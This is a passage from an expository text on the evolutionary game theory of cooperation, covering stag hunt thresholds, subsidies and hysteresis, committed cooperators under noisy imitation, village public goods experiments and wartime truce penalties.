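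Well-connected people reach many others, but they face pressure from many who have not changed, and often switch back. When Mittal and colleagues made the switch irreversible, paying the well-connected was the best choice in many more cases. In societies split into two camps that rarely mix, paying the willing camp did little to change the resistant one.

### Why the way back is different

Suppose the government changes the subsidy slowly. A population with hardly any cooperators stays that way until s reaches about 2, and then cooperation takes over. If the subsidy falls back to zero, cooperation survives, because a lone defector still loses R − T = 1. It collapses only if s drops below −1, which means a charge of more than 1 on cooperating. After that, only a subsidy of about 2 will restore it. Between −1 and 2 both outcomes are stable, and which one we see depends on the population's history,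 an effect called hysteresis.

*Emergence* (2025) describes the same loop in a model from physics, adapted to people who differ in their inclinations and imitate each other. If imitation is weak, the average choice follows the incentive smoothly and there is no loop. If imitation is strong, trust that has collapsed returns only when the incentive passes a critical value higher than the one at which it collapsed. A small increase in the incentive can then have a large effect near that higher value and almost none elsewhere.

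Field evidence also suggests that cooperation is easier to lose than to regain. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages. Players tended to stay in either a low state, contributing about 4 lempiras on average, or a high state, contributing about 9. The chance of moving from high to low was 2.6% per round, and the chance of moving from low to high was 0.9%. If those rates continued indefinitely, players would spend about three quarters of their time in the low state.

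Villages where about 60% or more of the players contributed above a certain level in the first round were very likely to end with high cooperation, and villages below that share rarely did. The experimenters did not assign these starting shares, so villages with higher starting shares may also have differed in other ways that helped them later.

Hysteresis depends on people continuing to behave as they did before the rules changed. They did not do this in the experiment that changed the group size partway through. People might also treat the end of a subsidy as a fresh start, and the model does not predict how much they would cooperate at first.

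### Committed cooperators

Some people cooperate regardless of their payoff. If they make up a share z of the population and everyone else defects, each defector would earn 4z by cooperating and 2 + z by defecting, so defectors switch only if z is above two thirds. In a well-mixed population whose members never move to a strategy that earns less, the committed share must therefore exceed x*, which in this stag hunt means a majority.

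Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, derive the same condition and show that random fluctuations help a smaller committed group tip the population. The average wait for cooperation to break out grows exponentially with the area between the payoff curves from z up to the threshold, which here is (2 − 3z)²/6. If a third of the population is committed to cooperating, this area is a quarter of what it would be with no committed cooperators, so a wait of a million periods would shrink to about 30. However, the fluctuations in this model affect the population as a whole. If people make mistakes independently, the mistakes largely cancel in a big population, and the wait stays long.

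Imperfect copying reduces the required number of committed cooperators much more. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) model agents who compare payoffs with a randomly chosen agent and copy that agent with a probability that rises with how much more it earns. A parameter β sets how closely copying follows payoffs. Agents sometimes copy someone who earns less, which helps cooperation spread because committed cooperators can be copied but never change.

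Their equation also gives the number for our stag hunt. Let x be the total share of cooperators, including the committed share z. Defectors copy cooperators at a rate proportional to x, and only the uncommitted cooperators, a share x − z, can go the other way. The two copying probabilities have the ratio e^(β(3x − 2)). Cooperation therefore grows all the way if, for every x below 2/3,

z > x[1 − e^(−β(2 − 3x))]

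The last column of the table gives the share of committed defectors that would destroy cooperation in a population where everyone else cooperates.

| β | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less | Committed cooperators needed | Committed defectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | practically 0 | 65% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 54% | 23% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 3% | 0.8% |

Noise helps any committed group, and at every level of noise this game needs far fewer committed defectors than committed cooperators.

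Cardillo and Masuda studied a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. The tipping point was about 0.4 committed cooperators per ordinary player (29% of the population) at β = 10, and about 0.08 (7%) at β = 1. With nearly strict copying, they found no tipping point. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and β = 10, cooperation took over at about 15%, probably because each agent played only about ten games between decisions, so chance had more effect on payoffs. On networks, the tipping point was slightly lower still. In the prisoner's dilemma, committed cooperators generally had no tipping point under this copying rule, except on networks where a few agents have very many neighbours. On those networks, cooperation rose sharply once committed cooperators made up more than 25% of the population.

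Estimates for real societies vary even more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (2024), a review, gives a range of 3.5% to 40%. The most direct evidence it describes is an experiment by Centola and others in which people had to agree on a name for a face. The critical mass was about 25%. Two names for a face are equally good, so the threshold x* would be 50%, about twice the critical mass observed. The 3.5% figure comes from research on protest movements, which can succeed without most people changing their behaviour, so it is weak evidence about the tipping point of a stag hunt.

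Commitment can also be temporary, like a subsidy. Huang and colleagues simulated hunters on a grid who could catch a hare alone or a stag with enough partners. In short games where a stag took three to seven hunters to catch, groups did best when everyone pursued a stag for about half the game and then reconsidered. Hunters who stayed committed for longer kept chasing stags that others were about to catch. Committed hunters did not help when two hunters were enough, and having a few committed hunters made no difference when a stag needed seven or more. In mixed groups, the most committed hunters usually earned less than the flexible ones, so it is unclear why anyone would remain committed.

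### Tipping a population out of cooperation

Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino (2026), in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime*, study the reverse of a subsidy, a penalty on cooperation. In the First World War, opposing units often arranged informal truces, but their commanders wanted them to fight. The paper models the choice between truce and attack as a stag hunt in which the command imposes a penalty e on units that keep the peace. With our payoffs, the threshold becomes (2 + e)/3. A penalty of 0.5 raises it from 67% to 83%, and any penalty above R − T = 1 makes full cooperation unstable. A temporary penalty is enough, because once fighting has taken over, it continues after the penalty ends unless two thirds of the units stop attacking.

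Less drastic changes can fail in either direction. In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) assume that a society stays at its old equilibrium for as long as that equilibrium survives a reform. In one of their examples, two hunters earn 4 each from a stag and 2 each from hares, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag earns 1. Cooperation spreads once more than 40% of the population hunts stag, so it has the larger basin, but a society of hare hunters keeps hunting hares. They conclude that a tax, a subsidy or a new option changes nothing if the old behaviour remains an equilibrium, and they favour banning or replacing the option that supports it.

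Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume this inertia, but the replicator equation produces it for any population that starts close enough to the old equilibrium. In our stag hunt, sorting of r = 0.2 makes the two basins equal in size, and a population with 5% cooperators still ends up defecting. Combining sorting with a subsidy works better, because with that much sorting a subsidy of 1.2 instead of 2 is enough to make cooperation spread from any positive share.
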